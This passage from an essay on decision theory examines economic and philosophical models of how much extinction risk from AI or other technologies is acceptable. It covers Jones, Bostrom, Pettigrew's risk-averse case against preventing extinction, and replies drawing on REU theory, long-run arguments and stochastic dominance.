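| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At *γ* = 2, going from 10% growth to unlimited consumption raises the cut-off only from 4.9% to 7.1%. When *γ* is 1 (log utility) or below, utility has no ceiling, so the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for unlimited consumption. Jones finds that unappealing, and notes that much of the economics literature uses a *γ* above 1. The conclusion that wealth cannot justify much risk therefore depends on a judgment about the value of great wealth, which economists have had no chance to test at levels close to these.

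### Why longer lives justify more risk

Halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and the cut-offs at *γ* = 2 and 3 jump to between 26% and 31%. They rise because a longer life adds whole years, each worth about as much as the years people already have, while extra consumption can only bring the utility of each year a little closer to its upper bound.

Most of the jump comes from how the planner discounts the future. The effective discount rate is 1% plus the death rate, so it falls from 2% to 1.5% when AI halves mortality. This raises the value of a constant yearly benefit from 50 times its yearly amount (1/0.02) to about 67 times (1/0.015). *G* is therefore 4/3 and the break-even chance is 25%, before counting any gain in consumption.

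Greater concern for the future strengthens both the case against risking extinction for more consumption and the case for risking it for longer lives. Jones lowers the discount rate until the effective rate with AI is almost zero. If AI brings unlimited consumption but leaves mortality unchanged, the cut-off at *γ* = 2 falls to 3.1%, because extinction now destroys a more valuable future. If AI also halves mortality, the cut-off rises to 91%.

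That last figure partly reflects a growing population. The model holds the birth rate fixed, so longer lives mean more people, and the planner values each additional person fully. The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) lets AI raise population growth from 1% to 2% a year and tries several ways of valuing the extra people. The accepted chance of extinction is 52% if value rises in proportion to population, 36% if it rises with the logarithm of population, and 8% under a more sharply curved function. Longer lives can therefore have diminishing returns, as wealth does, if one thinks that each additional person adds less value than the last.

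### Spending to reduce the risk

Neither of these models allows society to make the AI safer. Jones (2025) assumes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that people will develop AI and asks how much they should pay to reduce the danger. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

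In the baseline case, AI carries a one-time 1% chance of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. With *γ* = 2 and no value placed on future generations, people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Counting one future generation as large as the present population raises the recommended spending to 29.5% of GDP.

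Jones then runs 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP and is at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations. In the rest, it is almost always zero because the danger is very small or spending does little to reduce it.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find a similar willingness to pay. Their planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid an extinction risk that seems almost negligible, particularly when AI makes the economy grow fast and the planner discounts the future only slightly.

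A society with *γ* = 2 could therefore have good reason both to build AI and to spend heavily on safety. If the only choices were to refuse an AI that brings 10% growth or to build it at a 1% risk, refusing would be a mistake, because the risk is below the 4.9% cut-off. But people who are already well off lose little by giving up some consumption, so they should be willing to trade a good deal of it for a lower chance of dying.

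### Surgery for a fatal condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers AI that greatly exceeds human abilities and asks what would be best for people alive now. He compares developing it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die soon, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die too unless medicine changes radically. A superintelligent AI might cure diseases and reverse aging, so refusing to build it is also dangerous for each of us.

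His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If it succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that constant risk, life expectancy is about 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

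(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. In terms of the earlier formula, *G* is 35. If life after the launch is also twice as good per year, the limit rises to 98.6%. If success adds only 20 years, it is 33%, or 67% with the doubled quality of life.

Bostrom accepts that most people probably value an extra decade more if they would otherwise have 30 years than if they would have 1,390. He represents this with the same family of curves that Jones uses, applied to years of life instead of consumption. Utility is proportional to years raised to the power 1 − *γ*, so the limit becomes 1 − 35^(−(1−*γ*)). Studies in health economics suggest that *γ* is between about 0.15 and 0.35. The next table applies these values to a choice between launching now and never launching. The last column also discounts future years by 3% a year, his medium rate, which reduces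 *G* from 35 to about 1.8.

| *γ* over years of life | Limit without discounting | Limit with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 44% |
| 0.15 | 95% | 39% |
| 0.26 | 93% | 35% |
| 0.35 | 90% | 32% |

Curvature alone makes little difference because a 35-fold gain is so large. Someone who does not discount future years would refuse a 10% risk only if *γ* were about 0.97 or higher. Discounting matters much more, because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future. If life after the launch is twice as good, the highest acceptable risk with 3% discounting and *γ* = 0.26 is about 61%.

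The values of *γ* in the table may be too low for this choice. A person with *γ* = 0.26 would accept up to a 40% chance of dying today in order to double their remaining lifespan. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a 50% chance, and many would surely refuse 40% too. Nobody knows whether a curve that fits people's judgments about ordinary lifespans would also fit at 1,400 years.

These curves also have no ceiling, since *γ* is below 1. If the rest of a person's life could never be worth more than twice as much as 40 ordinary years, the limit could never exceed 50%, however long the new life lasted. On one such view, a life is more or less complete at about 70 and further years add little. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that old age seems less worth prolonging mainly because it now brings illness, loneliness and loss of independence. His argument explains why someone might wrongly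 think a life is complete at 70, but it does not show that value keeps rising steeply for another thousand years.

### A chance that everyone dies, or a certainty that most do

In a footnote, Bostrom writes that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. His simple model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97% of people, with the other 3% living for 1,400 years. Critics find the certain death of 97% horrifying. They add that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think a 97% chance of everyone dying is worse, since 3% of people surviving for certain could have descendants and continue much of what we value.

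Jones's models make the same assumption. Jones acknowledges that many people consider a 10% chance of extinction worse than the death of 10% of the population, and that this could lead to lower cut-offs.

Bostrom has replied that he did not mean that a 97% risk is acceptable. His simple model shows only that a launch raises life expectancy up to that level of risk, and his later models add some of the factors it omits. He also suggests that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing a technology to go ahead, even if the consequences are equal, and that the lottery leaves people with radically unequal lives. These differences help explain why the second deal seems so repugnant, but they do not answer the point about descendants, whom none of these models count.

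In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to that omission in particular, because Bostrom's earlier work emphasized the vast number of people who could live in the far future. Häggström also doubts that the model reflects what living people want. He expects that most people, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would dismiss the question rather than say 95%, 20% or even 1%. He fears that readers will take the paper as support for rushing ahead, while Bostrom can retreat to the modest claim that he was only working out one moral perspective.

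Bostrom does limit the claim in that way. He leaves future generations to later work and states that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He has since said that he considers the paper's perspective one plausible part of a more complicated view, not the whole truth. He also discusses concern for others. Old people may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may want to hurry for their parents' sake, and he thinks these could roughly cancel out. Häggström points out that this covers only concern for people alive today. The model leaves out the preference of a living person who would give up years of life to keep humanity going.

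Both models also leave out the possibility of a miserable future. In the running example, such a future is as bad as a flourishing one is good, and twice as likely as extinction. Adding it with these assumptions lowers Bostrom's undiscounted limit from 97% to about 58%. In Jones's simplest case, with *γ* = 2 and unlimited consumption, the limit falls from 14% to about 9%.

### Wealth or survival, and whether refusing is safe

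The two models disagree mostly because they assume different benefits. If AI in Jones's richer model brought unlimited consumption and cut the yearly death rate to 1 in 1,400, the planner with *γ* = 2 would accept a risk of about 50%. Bostrom's model gives 44% with 3% discounting and no curvature. Most of the gap between those figures and 97% comes from not discounting future years. Jones's low cut-offs assume that AI brings only wealth, so they don't apply for a reader who expects AI to end aging.

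Whether counting future generations favors refusing AI depends on whether longer lives reduce births. If the same number of people are born each year with or without AI, doubling lifespans eventually doubles the population. Jones finds that a planner who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to achieve this. But if the world can support only a fixed number of people at a time, longer lives mean fewer births. The total number of years lived stays the same, so longer lives would not justify any risk of extinction to a planner who counts only years lived.

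The models also differ about what happens to people who refuse AI. In Jones's version without medical gains, they still live well and grow steadily richer, and they die at the same rate as they would with AI. In Bostrom's simple model, they have 40 years left on average. If ordinary medicine raised that to 400 years without superintelligence, his 97% limit would fall to 71%.

The comparison with surgery fits an individual who will die without treatment, but it fits humanity less well because humanity can outlive everyone now alive. Bostrom replies that humanity faces other threats to its survival, which may grow as other powerful technologies appear, and that superintelligence might reduce them. If those threats are small, refusing to build superintelligence is fatal for each living person but fairly safe for the species, so people who agree about every probability can still disagree about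 whether to build it.

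## The case that risk aversion counts against preventing extinction

In the models of Jones and Bostrom, extinction is the worst possible outcome, so a risk-averse person always has some reason to prevent it. But survival could also lead to a miserable future. Pettigrew argues that a risk-averse person who takes this into account may have reason to let humanity end, or even to hasten its end.

Pettigrew offers this argument as a challenge to longtermism, not as a recommendation. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most in deciding what we should do now. He thinks the conclusion must be wrong but says he cannot find the step where the argument fails. The argument is relevant to bans because people often defend bans as a way to prevent human extinction.

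### A donor and four possible futures

Longtermists often favor spending money on preventing extinction because the future could contain so many happy lives that even a tiny increase in the chance of reaching it seems to do more good than anything else. Pettigrew tests this reasoning on a donor who can keep a large sum of money or give it to one of two charities. The Happy Future Fund works to reduce the risk of extinction and improve people's prospects. The Quiet End Foundation, an imaginary charity, works toward a peaceful and painless end to humanity.

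The value of a future is the total happiness in it minus the total suffering. One unit of value is one year of an extraordinarily happy life.

| Future | What happens | Value | Chance if the donor keeps the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | About 10 billion people at a time live wonderful lives for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | Humanity lasts long with mediocre lives, or less long with happier ones | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
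| Extinction | Humanity dies out within a century, after mediocre lives | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long miserable | About 10 billion people at a time suffer for a billion years, perhaps enslaved by a small ruling group | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

Pettigrew grants longtermists their assumption that the long happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. They base it on the great rise in average well-being over the past thousand years.

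A gift to either charity changes the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. (He writes 1 in 10,000 in both the draft and the published paper, but his formulas and results fit 1 in 100,000.) The chances of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion. A gift to the Happy Future Fund multiplies each of them by 1 + 0.00001/0.99, which raises the chance of the long happy future by about 1 in 10 billion and that of the miserable one by about 1 in a trillion. Nearly all the probability taken from extinction goes to the middling future.

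These changes are tiny, but the values are so large that the gift raises expected utility by about a billion units. Saving 100 young children for certain would add about 7,000 years of life, and those years would be less happy. A donor who maximizes expected utility therefore chooses the Happy Future Fund and ranks the Quiet End Foundation last.

### How risk aversion reverses the ranking

Now suppose the donor follows REU with *k* = 1.5. The weights on the best and worst futures are

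long miserable future: 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1.5 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

long happy future: (10⁻⁵)^1.5 ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁸.

The happy future's weight falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 3 in 100 million, while the miserable future's rises from 1 to 1.5 in 10 million. The miserable future now has almost five times the weight of the happy one, although it is 100 times less likely. The table breaks down the effect of a gift to the Happy Future Fund, in millions of units.

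| Effect of the gift | Change in expected utility | Change in REU at *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Long happy future becomes more likely | +1,010 | +4.8 |
| Middling future becomes more likely than before, and extinction less | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Long miserable future becomes more likely | −10.1 | −15.2 |
| Total | +1,001 | −8.9 |

A gift to the Quiet End Foundation has the opposite effects, so it raises REU by about 8.9 million. The donor should prefer making this gift to keeping the money, and keeping the money to funding the prevention of extinction. The ranking reverses once *k* exceeds about 1.41, far below Buchak's rough limit of 2.58.

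Most of the reversal comes from the first row. Risk aversion makes the added chance of misery count 50% more, but it cuts the benefit of the added chance of happiness by more than 99%. Buchak's donor likewise places very little value on a small chance of a superb outcome. In Pettigrew's model, almost all of the expected benefit of preventing extinction comes from such a chance.

To turn this into moral advice, Pettigrew assumes that morality determines how good each future is, while the donor's attitude to risk determines how to choose among uncertain prospects. He also argues that even risk-neutral donors should choose the Quiet End Foundation, because someone choosing for others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them.

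### Other views of what makes a future good

Pettigrew argues that counting the happiness and suffering of animals or artificial minds, as well as humans, does not avoid this conclusion, because a long future could hold vast numbers of them in misery as well as in happiness. If they would exist mainly in the long futures, including them strengthens the case for the Quiet End Foundation. He points out that the average well-being of livestock has fallen sharply while that of humans has risen.

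Art, science and philosophy are more promising. If they are good in themselves, and not only because people enjoy them, they make the happy future better. Their absence adds nothing bad to the miserable future, so the two futures are no longer equally far from zero in value. Pettigrew finds that risk aversion still favors the Quiet End Foundation at *k* = 1.5 unless these goods multiply the value of the happy future by more than about 2.5. At *k* = 1.6, the threshold rises to about 8.5.

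Some people also want to count the satisfaction of preferences, since almost everyone wants humanity to continue. Others argue that we owe it to earlier generations to keep humanity going, because they worked and made sacrifices on the understanding that there would be later ones. Pettigrew replies to both that people want humanity to continue in a way that is good on balance. Our ancestors presumably wanted that too, so a billion years of misery would satisfy neither wish.

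Another reply is that humanity's existence has value in itself, beyond the happiness of the people in it. The philosopher Johann Frick compares humanity in this respect to wonders of nature. If this value is large enough, survival is worth protecting even at some risk of misery. Pettigrew thinks we value humanity's existence because of what people can do, such as make art, love one another and make each other happy. In the miserable future they never do these things, so in his view their existence adds no value to that future. He also suggests that misery caused by human cruelty might be even worse than the same amount of suffering from another cause.

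This answer is plausible for the miserable future, but it leaves out the middling one, where many people do make art and care for each other. And the middling future has a 99% chance, so even a modest addition to its value matters. At *k* = 1.5, an extra 6 × 10¹¹ units would be enough to make preventing extinction worthwhile again. That is less than a ten-millionth of the value of the long happy future. (This figure and the others in the next paragraph come from rerunning Pettigrew's model, and are not his own.)

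We can reach the same result without claiming that existence has value in itself, because the model puts a very low value on the middling future. If that future lasts the full billion years, an average year of life in it is worth one hundred-millionth of a year in the happy future. If an ordinary year were instead worth one hundredth of a wonderful one, ten thousand years of such lives, with 10 billion people alive at a time, would already be worth 10¹² units, ten times Pettigrew's figure. Once the middling future is worth slightly more than that, the Happy Future Fund is the better choice at every *k* within Buchak's limit. Pettigrew could reply that the model also omits long futures that are moderately bad, and that adding them would weaken the case for the Fund. The result still depends heavily on how good the most likely future is, which his tests do not vary.

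### Changing the probabilities

Pettigrew varies several of the probabilities. He starts with a 1 in 100 chance of extinction, but for every *k* of 1.5 or more, the ranking is the same at any other chance. That includes the 1 in 50 that users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave in 2022 and the philosopher Toby Ord's 1 in 6. (Ord's estimate also covers other permanent catastrophes, such as a collapse of civilization from which humanity never recovers.) The ranking also holds if the donation changes the chance of extinction by as little as 1 in 10 million or as much as 1 in 100.

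The result is less secure if the charities also improve the future that humanity would have if it survived. Pettigrew lets both do so because the Quiet End Foundation could also spend its money this way. In his test, the improvements roughly double the chance of the long happy future and divide the chance of the miserable one by a number *n*. At *k* = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund ranks higher almost as soon as *n* rises above 1. At *k* = 1.7, the Quiet End Foundation ranks higher until *n* is nearly 5, and at *k* = 2 it still ranks higher at *n* = 9. A fairly small difference in risk aversion can therefore change the ranking.

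He sets the chance of a long happy future at 1 in 100,000, because there are so many ways for the future to turn out middling, and does not vary it by itself. The following check, which is not from his paper, changes that chance to find how risk averse the donor must be for the ranking to reverse. It keeps the happy future 100 times as likely as the miserable one and leaves the values and the 1% chance of extinction unchanged.

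| Chance of the long happy future | Chance of the long miserable future | Ranking reverses when *k* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1.41 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1.50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.67 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.0 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.0 |

At *k* = 1.5, the reversal disappears once the chance of a long happy future passes roughly 1 in 10,000. At a chance of 1 in 10, it would take more caution than Buchak considers reasonable. The pattern follows from the formula. If the best and worst futures are equally far from zero and we ignore the middling one, preventing extinction lowers REU when

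*p*ᵏ < *q*,

where *p* is the chance of the happy future and *q* the chance of the miserable one. Raising a very small *p* to a power makes it far smaller, but raising a moderate *p* to the same power changes it much less.

The reversal also depends on the probability of the miserable future. If the probability of the happy future is set back to 1 in 100,000, the reversal at *k* = 1.5 disappears when the miserable future is less likely than about 1 in 24 million. Nobody can estimate probabilities this small well enough to tell 1 in 10 million from 1 in 24 million.

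*Choosing a future for humanity* (Cardiff University, 2021) gives an earlier version of the argument with only three possible futures: extinction, a trillion happy lives and a trillion miserable ones. A gift to the Happy Future Fund raises the chance of the happy lives by 0.0002 percentage points and the chance of the miserable ones by 0.0001 points. A gift to the Quiet End Foundation lowers both chances by 0.0001 points. The post concludes that even slightly risk-averse people should choose the Quiet End Foundation, but it gives no starting probabilities. If the three futures were equally likely, a donor would need a *k* above about 1.58 to prefer the Quiet End Foundation, which is more than slight risk aversion.

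People who cannot settle on one probability may prefer to use a range. Pettigrew argues that this would not rescue longtermism, because the usual rules for choosing with a range all favor an option that is best on every probability in it, and the Quiet End Foundation is best across a wide range. But at *k* = 1.5, no option is best on every probability in a range that includes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a long happy future.

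### What the argument implies for bans

Suppose that, in the running example, a safety measure reduces the extinction risk from building the technology without changing the ratio between the probabilities of the flourishing future (70%) and the miserable one (20%). A risk-averse person would welcome it at any *k* below about 10. Pettigrew's reasoning therefore doesn't apply for someone who accepts probabilities close to these. It matters for people who think a long and wonderful future is very unlikely whatever we do.

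For them, a ban's value depends heavily on which catastrophe it prevents. The next table applies Pettigrew's model to three possible bans. In the last two, any probability the ban removes goes to the middling future.

| What the ban does | Change in expected utility | Change in REU at *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, with the other futures in their old proportions | +1 billion | −8.9 million |
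| Lowers the chance of long misery by a tenth, from 1 in 10 million to 0.9 in 10 million | +100 billion | +150 billion |
| Rules out both the long happy and the long miserable future | −99 trillion | +1.2 trillion |

The first ban has the same effects as a gift to the Happy Future Fund, so a cautious person should oppose it even if it costs nothing. Risk aversion makes the second more attractive. The third resembles giving up a technology that could lead either to a wonderful future or to permanent oppression. A risk-neutral person would find that ban disastrous because it gives up the long happy future, while someone with *k* = 1.5 would support it.

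A ban on mirror life is closest to the first case, since people fear that the organisms would cause mass death, not lasting oppression. So the argument counts against a ban that gives up almost nothing, only because the people it saves might have miserable descendants. Few supporters of risk aversion will want to accept this conclusion.

With AI, the two dangers are harder to separate. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* notes that many measures help against both extinction and totalitarianism. Pausing AI development would give the world more time to prepare for all sorts of risks. Other measures, such as preventing people from using AI to create biological threats, mainly reduce the risk of extinction. Pettigrew's reasoning would support a restriction on AI that made lasting tyranny less likely, even if it also prevented extinction. In his model, preventing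 a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction makes misery more likely by only 1 in a trillion, so a small direct reduction in the chance of tyranny would outweigh that increase.

### Improving the future instead of ending it

Pettigrew does not give the donor the option of spending all her money on making a miserable future less likely. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, object that this would be a better response to the danger, for example by working against permanent totalitarianism, factory farming, war or poverty.

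Suppose that two programs reduce the chance of a miserable future by the same amount, but one replaces it with extinction and the other with a middling or happy future. The second program is better at any level of risk aversion. For any given value, it offers at least as high a chance of a future at least that good, and for some values it offers a higher chance. REU depends only on these chances and the values, and a higher chance never gets a lower weight.

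In Pettigrew's model, the second program would not have to achieve much. A gift to the Quiet End Foundation lowers the chance of a miserable future by about 1 in a trillion, only a hundred-thousandth of the existing chance. Any program that achieved the same reduction by making the future better would be a better choice for every donor, cautious or not.

The comparison assumes the two programs are equally effective, and they may not be. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh acknowledge that the threats that could make a long future miserable are hard to eliminate and could return later, whereas extinction would remove them for good. They answer that people are very unlikely to end humanity by voluntary means. Realistic attempts would probably involve violence and could make a miserable future more likely. Direct improvements are more feasible and would often help people alive now.

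In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) give some support to the idea that direct improvement is possible. They argue against Bostrom's principle that anyone who wants to improve humanity's long-term prospects should focus overwhelmingly on reducing existential risk, the risk of extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential. In their view, people can also substantially influence the long-term future by affecting which values, institutions and distributions of power become locked in. They are not answering Pettigrew, and their main claim does not involve risk aversion. But if they are right, a donor who fears a miserable future has a better option than either of Pettigrew's charities.

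Pettigrew anticipates part of this reply in his test with *n*, which lets the Quiet End Foundation improve the future too. This makes the comparison between his two charities fair, but it does not explain why a donor should pay for extinction at all when she could spend everything on improving the future.

The reply defeats the recommendation to hasten extinction, but it does not show that preventing extinction is good. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh say in a note that extinction sooner might still be better than extinction later if those were the only options, but their point is that we have others. A longtermist can accept all of this and move money from preventing extinction to improving the future. Someone who supports a ban only because it would keep humanity alive still needs a reason to think that survival is worth having by risk-averse standards.

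### Does the conclusion discredit the theory?

Many people will instead think that a theory of rational choice is wrong if it implies that we should end humanity to avoid a 1 in 10 million chance of a terrible future, when a wonderful one is 100 times as likely. Buchak's theory is meant to allow for ordinary caution, and ordinary cautious people would find this conclusion insane.

Pettigrew has answered that expected utility theory also has strange implications at this scale. On his values, raising the chance of the long happy future by 1 in 100 billion is worth 100 million years of wonderful life. Saving a million young children would add about 70 million years of ordinary life, so maximizing expected utility would mean letting the children die to secure that tiny increase in probability. If strange implications about the far future refute the risk-averse theory, they also refute expected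 utility theory.

He also suggests that people may reject the conclusion because they do not believe that a future's value is simply its total happiness minus its suffering. That may be true of many, but the argument depends instead on the worst futures being about as bad as the best are good. Many people who care about more than happiness would accept that comparison, yet it is hard to imagine them agreeing on that basis that humanity should end.

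The first answer is better, but it still leaves REU in a weaker position than expected utility theory. Much of the support for REU comes from judgments about particular cases, such as Sheila's choice of nature reserve and the Allais gambles, so REU loses more support when it conflicts with a very strong judgment of this kind. Defenders of expected utility can accept some strange advice because they also have general arguments for their rule that do not depend on such judgments.

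A supporter of REU can keep the theory and still favor preventing extinction by assigning a higher probability to a long happy future or a higher value to the middling future. But then whether REU favors preventing extinction depends on estimates that nobody can make with any confidence. With Pettigrew's values, expected utility theory favors protecting human survival whenever the happy future is more likely than the miserable one, while REU with *k* = 1.5 may not favor it even when the happy future is 100 times as likely.

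## The case for ignoring attitudes to risk

Some philosophers hold that a moral choice should depend only on how good each outcome would be and how probable it is. On this view, someone deciding on a ban should compare expected values. In the running example, she should build, however cautious she is in her own affairs. The arguments for this view are good for most choices, but weaker for one as large as whether to give up a technology forever.

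### Plans that a cautious society would abandon

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms maximizes the expected utility of some utility function. People who follow REU reject one of these axioms, independence. Suppose you prefer X to Y. Independence requires you also to prefer a gamble that gives X with probability *p* and Z otherwise to one that gives Y with probability *p* and Z otherwise. Since Z is the same in both gambles, it should make no difference. People who make the usual Allais choices violate this axiom.

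Violating it can lead people to make a plan and then drop it. Suppose nobody knows yet whether the technology in the running example is possible, and the chance that it is possible is 50%. If it is impossible, humanity gets the same future as under a ban, worth 1. A society with *k* = 2 decides in advance what it will do if the technology turns out to be possible. The REU of planning to build is

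−1,000 + 1,000 × 0.9² + 1 × 0.85² + 999 × 0.35² ≈ −67.

| When the society evaluates its options | REU of building | REU of banning |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone knows whether the technology is possible | −67 | 1 |
| After the technology proves possible | 130 | 1 |

The society resolves to ban the technology but later builds it, even though it has learned nothing in between that its plan did not already cover. At the start, a flourishing future has a probability of 0.35 and a weight of 0.12, while misery has a probability of 0.1 and a weight of 0.19. Once the technology proves possible, both probabilities double, but the weight on flourishing quadruples to 0.49 while the weight on misery does not quite double. A society that maximizes expected utility would build at both points.

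If the cautious society foresees its change of mind, it values leaving the decision until later at −67 and extinction at 0. It would therefore rather die out for certain than let itself decide later, even though it would then use the same rule and have the same values.

Buchak replies that people should evaluate whole plans rather than single steps. A cautious person cares about features of the whole plan, such as how bad its worst outcome is and how likely she is to avoid it, and evaluating a step on its own misses some of these features. If Buchak is right, a society that had good reason to plan a ban should carry it out. Decision theorists call sticking to a plan in this way resolute choice.

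The reply removes the inconsistency, but it requires the first society to ban the technology because of a possibility that everyone now knows to be false. A second society with the same values, which had known all along that the technology was possible, would build it. This is hard to accept when the ban is permanent, since later generations would have to maintain it because of what their ancestors did not know.

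The consistency argument also doesn't rule out a sharply curved utility function, which can support a ban. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, points out that the axioms don't determine how utility relates to objective goods such as lives saved. A consistent person could prefer a 51% chance of saving 10 lives to a 50% chance of saving 1,000, if each additional life added little enough to her utility.

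### Many gambles, or only one

If people should evaluate whole plans, the plan presumably covers all the risky choices they will ever make. Thoma argues in *Risk aversion and the long run* (2019) that REU then recommends approximately the same choices as expected utility theory. This is because the average result is almost certainly close to the expected value, as with Buchak's repeated coin flips.

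For example, suppose Sheila, the birdwatcher, has *k* = 2 and will make many trips, each with an independent 50% chance of 100 new species. The table gives the REU of always gambling, divided by the number of trips.

| Number of trips | REU per trip |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25 |
| 10 | 41.2 |
| 100 | 47.2 |
| 1,000 | 49.1 |

If the safe reserve offers 40 species, she should start gambling when she expects to make 8 trips. If it offers 49, she needs to expect about 800 trips.

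Long shots take far longer to average out. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, compares a donation that cures one person of blindness for certain with one that has a 1% chance of curing 101 people. At *k* = 2, a donor would have to face this choice about 321,000 times before always taking the long shot became the better policy. (Wilkinson gives the number as 11, which cannot be right, because after 11 long shots there is still a 90% chance that nobody has been cured.)

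In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao applies the argument to morality. All but the most risk-averse people would prefer that we consistently choose the option with the highest expected value over a long series of decisions, and Zhao thinks this preference should guide each choice in the series. A defender of REU could refuse to consider the series as a whole. Thoma answers that REU would then no longer describe a steady attitude to risk, which was supposed to be its attraction.

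Wilkinson accepts much of this and proves a general version of it. If enough other gambles follow a decision, REU will rank the options in that decision as expected value does, provided that the options differ in expected value and the risk function is continuous. But however many gambles follow, some decisions have stakes so high that a cautious person will still play safe. Wilkinson's examples include Harry Truman's decision whether to use nuclear weapons on Japan and Norman Borlaug's decision whether to work on new breeds of wheat. Defenders of the long-run argument tend to treat these cases as rare exceptions. Wilkinson replies that a moral theory most needs to be right when the stakes are highest, and this seems correct.

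The choice between building and banning is an exception of this kind, and the long-run argument also doesn't allow for the possibility that a catastrophe could prevent later choices. Repetition protects Sheila from a bad average because she can lose on Monday and go out again on Tuesday. A civilization that dies out cannot try again, and one that falls under permanent oppression may never choose freely again. If humanity faced ten dangerous technologies in turn and built them all, each with a 30% chance of catastrophe, it would have only a 2.8% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

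However, our civilization's fate may belong to a long series of gambles. If the universe contains many civilizations, someone who cares about its total value might treat what happens to ours as one gamble among a great many.

### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

Tarsney develops a precise version of this thought using stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates a ticket that pays $1 if the same coin lands heads, even though the dominated ticket pays more on heads. Nearly everyone, including people who follow REU, rejects dominated options.

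A gamble with a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of causing one death has an expected value of half a life saved. At *k* = 2 its REU is −1 + 3 × 0.25 = −0.25, so a cautious person would rather do nothing. Neither option dominates the other, because the gamble gives a better chance of saving two lives and doing nothing gives a better chance of avoiding a death.

But suppose this person cares about the total value of the world and is very unsure what that is. Pick any level of total value. The gamble lifts the world to that level if the world would otherwise have fallen short by up to two lives and she wins. It drops the world below that level if the world would otherwise have cleared it by less than one life and she loses. If each one-life step near that level has a probability of 1%, then

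- the chance of being lifted to the level is 0.5 × 2% = 1%
- the chance of dropping below it is 0.5 × 1% = 0.5%.

So the gamble makes the world half a percentage point more likely to reach that level. If the same is true at every other level, the gamble dominates doing nothing, and even an extremely cautious person should take it.

It has to be true at very low levels of value too. If the world's value could not otherwise fall below some minimum, losing the gamble might take it one life below that minimum, and a cautious person could object to that. Tarsney's result therefore needs a distribution with heavy tails, in which the probability of ever more extreme values falls off slowly. In this example, it is enough that the probability density never falls by more than half over a distance of three lives.

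Even modest uncertainty of this kind can rule out almost all caution. Tarsney considers someone who is 95% sure that the rest of the world's value lies within 500 lives of her best guess. Her uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution, whose tails thin out exponentially. She can take a gamble with a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two people. The gamble has positive expected value if the chance of saving them is above 25%, and it dominates doing nothing if that chance is above about 25.2%.

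Our actual uncertainty about the world's total value is surely much larger. Tarsney notes that the universe extends far beyond the part we can observe, that cosmologists know of no upper limit on its size, and that the beings in it might have good or bad lives on average. Anyone who gives even a little credence to a heavy-tailed distribution also has a heavy-tailed distribution overall, because the heaviest tail dominates at the extremes.

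The result is weaker for long shots. If the gamble could save 2,000 people instead of two, it has positive expected value when its chance of success is above 0.025%, but it dominates only when that chance is above about 0.3%, twelve times as high. If the middle half of one's uncertainty spans a billion lives, an option needs at least roughly a 1 in a billion chance of success to dominate saving one life for certain, however many lives are at stake. Pettigrew's donor raises the chance of a long happy future by 1 in 10 billion, which is below this threshold.

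### Can a ban be too big for the background?

Buchak accepts that a widely dispersed background can make risk-averse and risk-neutral people agree, but says it no longer does when a choice is large enough to swamp the background. An individual's donation is tiny compared with everything else that might happen, but everyone's donations together may not be, and a decision that determines the whole future of a civilization is larger still.

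In the running example, suppose our uncertainty about the value of the rest of the universe follows a Laplace distribution. Building then dominates banning when the 95% range extends at least 2,400 units on either side of the best guess, or 2.4 times the value of a flourishing future. In that case everyone should build, whatever their *k*. If the range is narrower, a sufficiently cautious person can still prefer the ban. No amount of uncertainty can make the ban dominate, because an option with the lower expected value cannot dominate.

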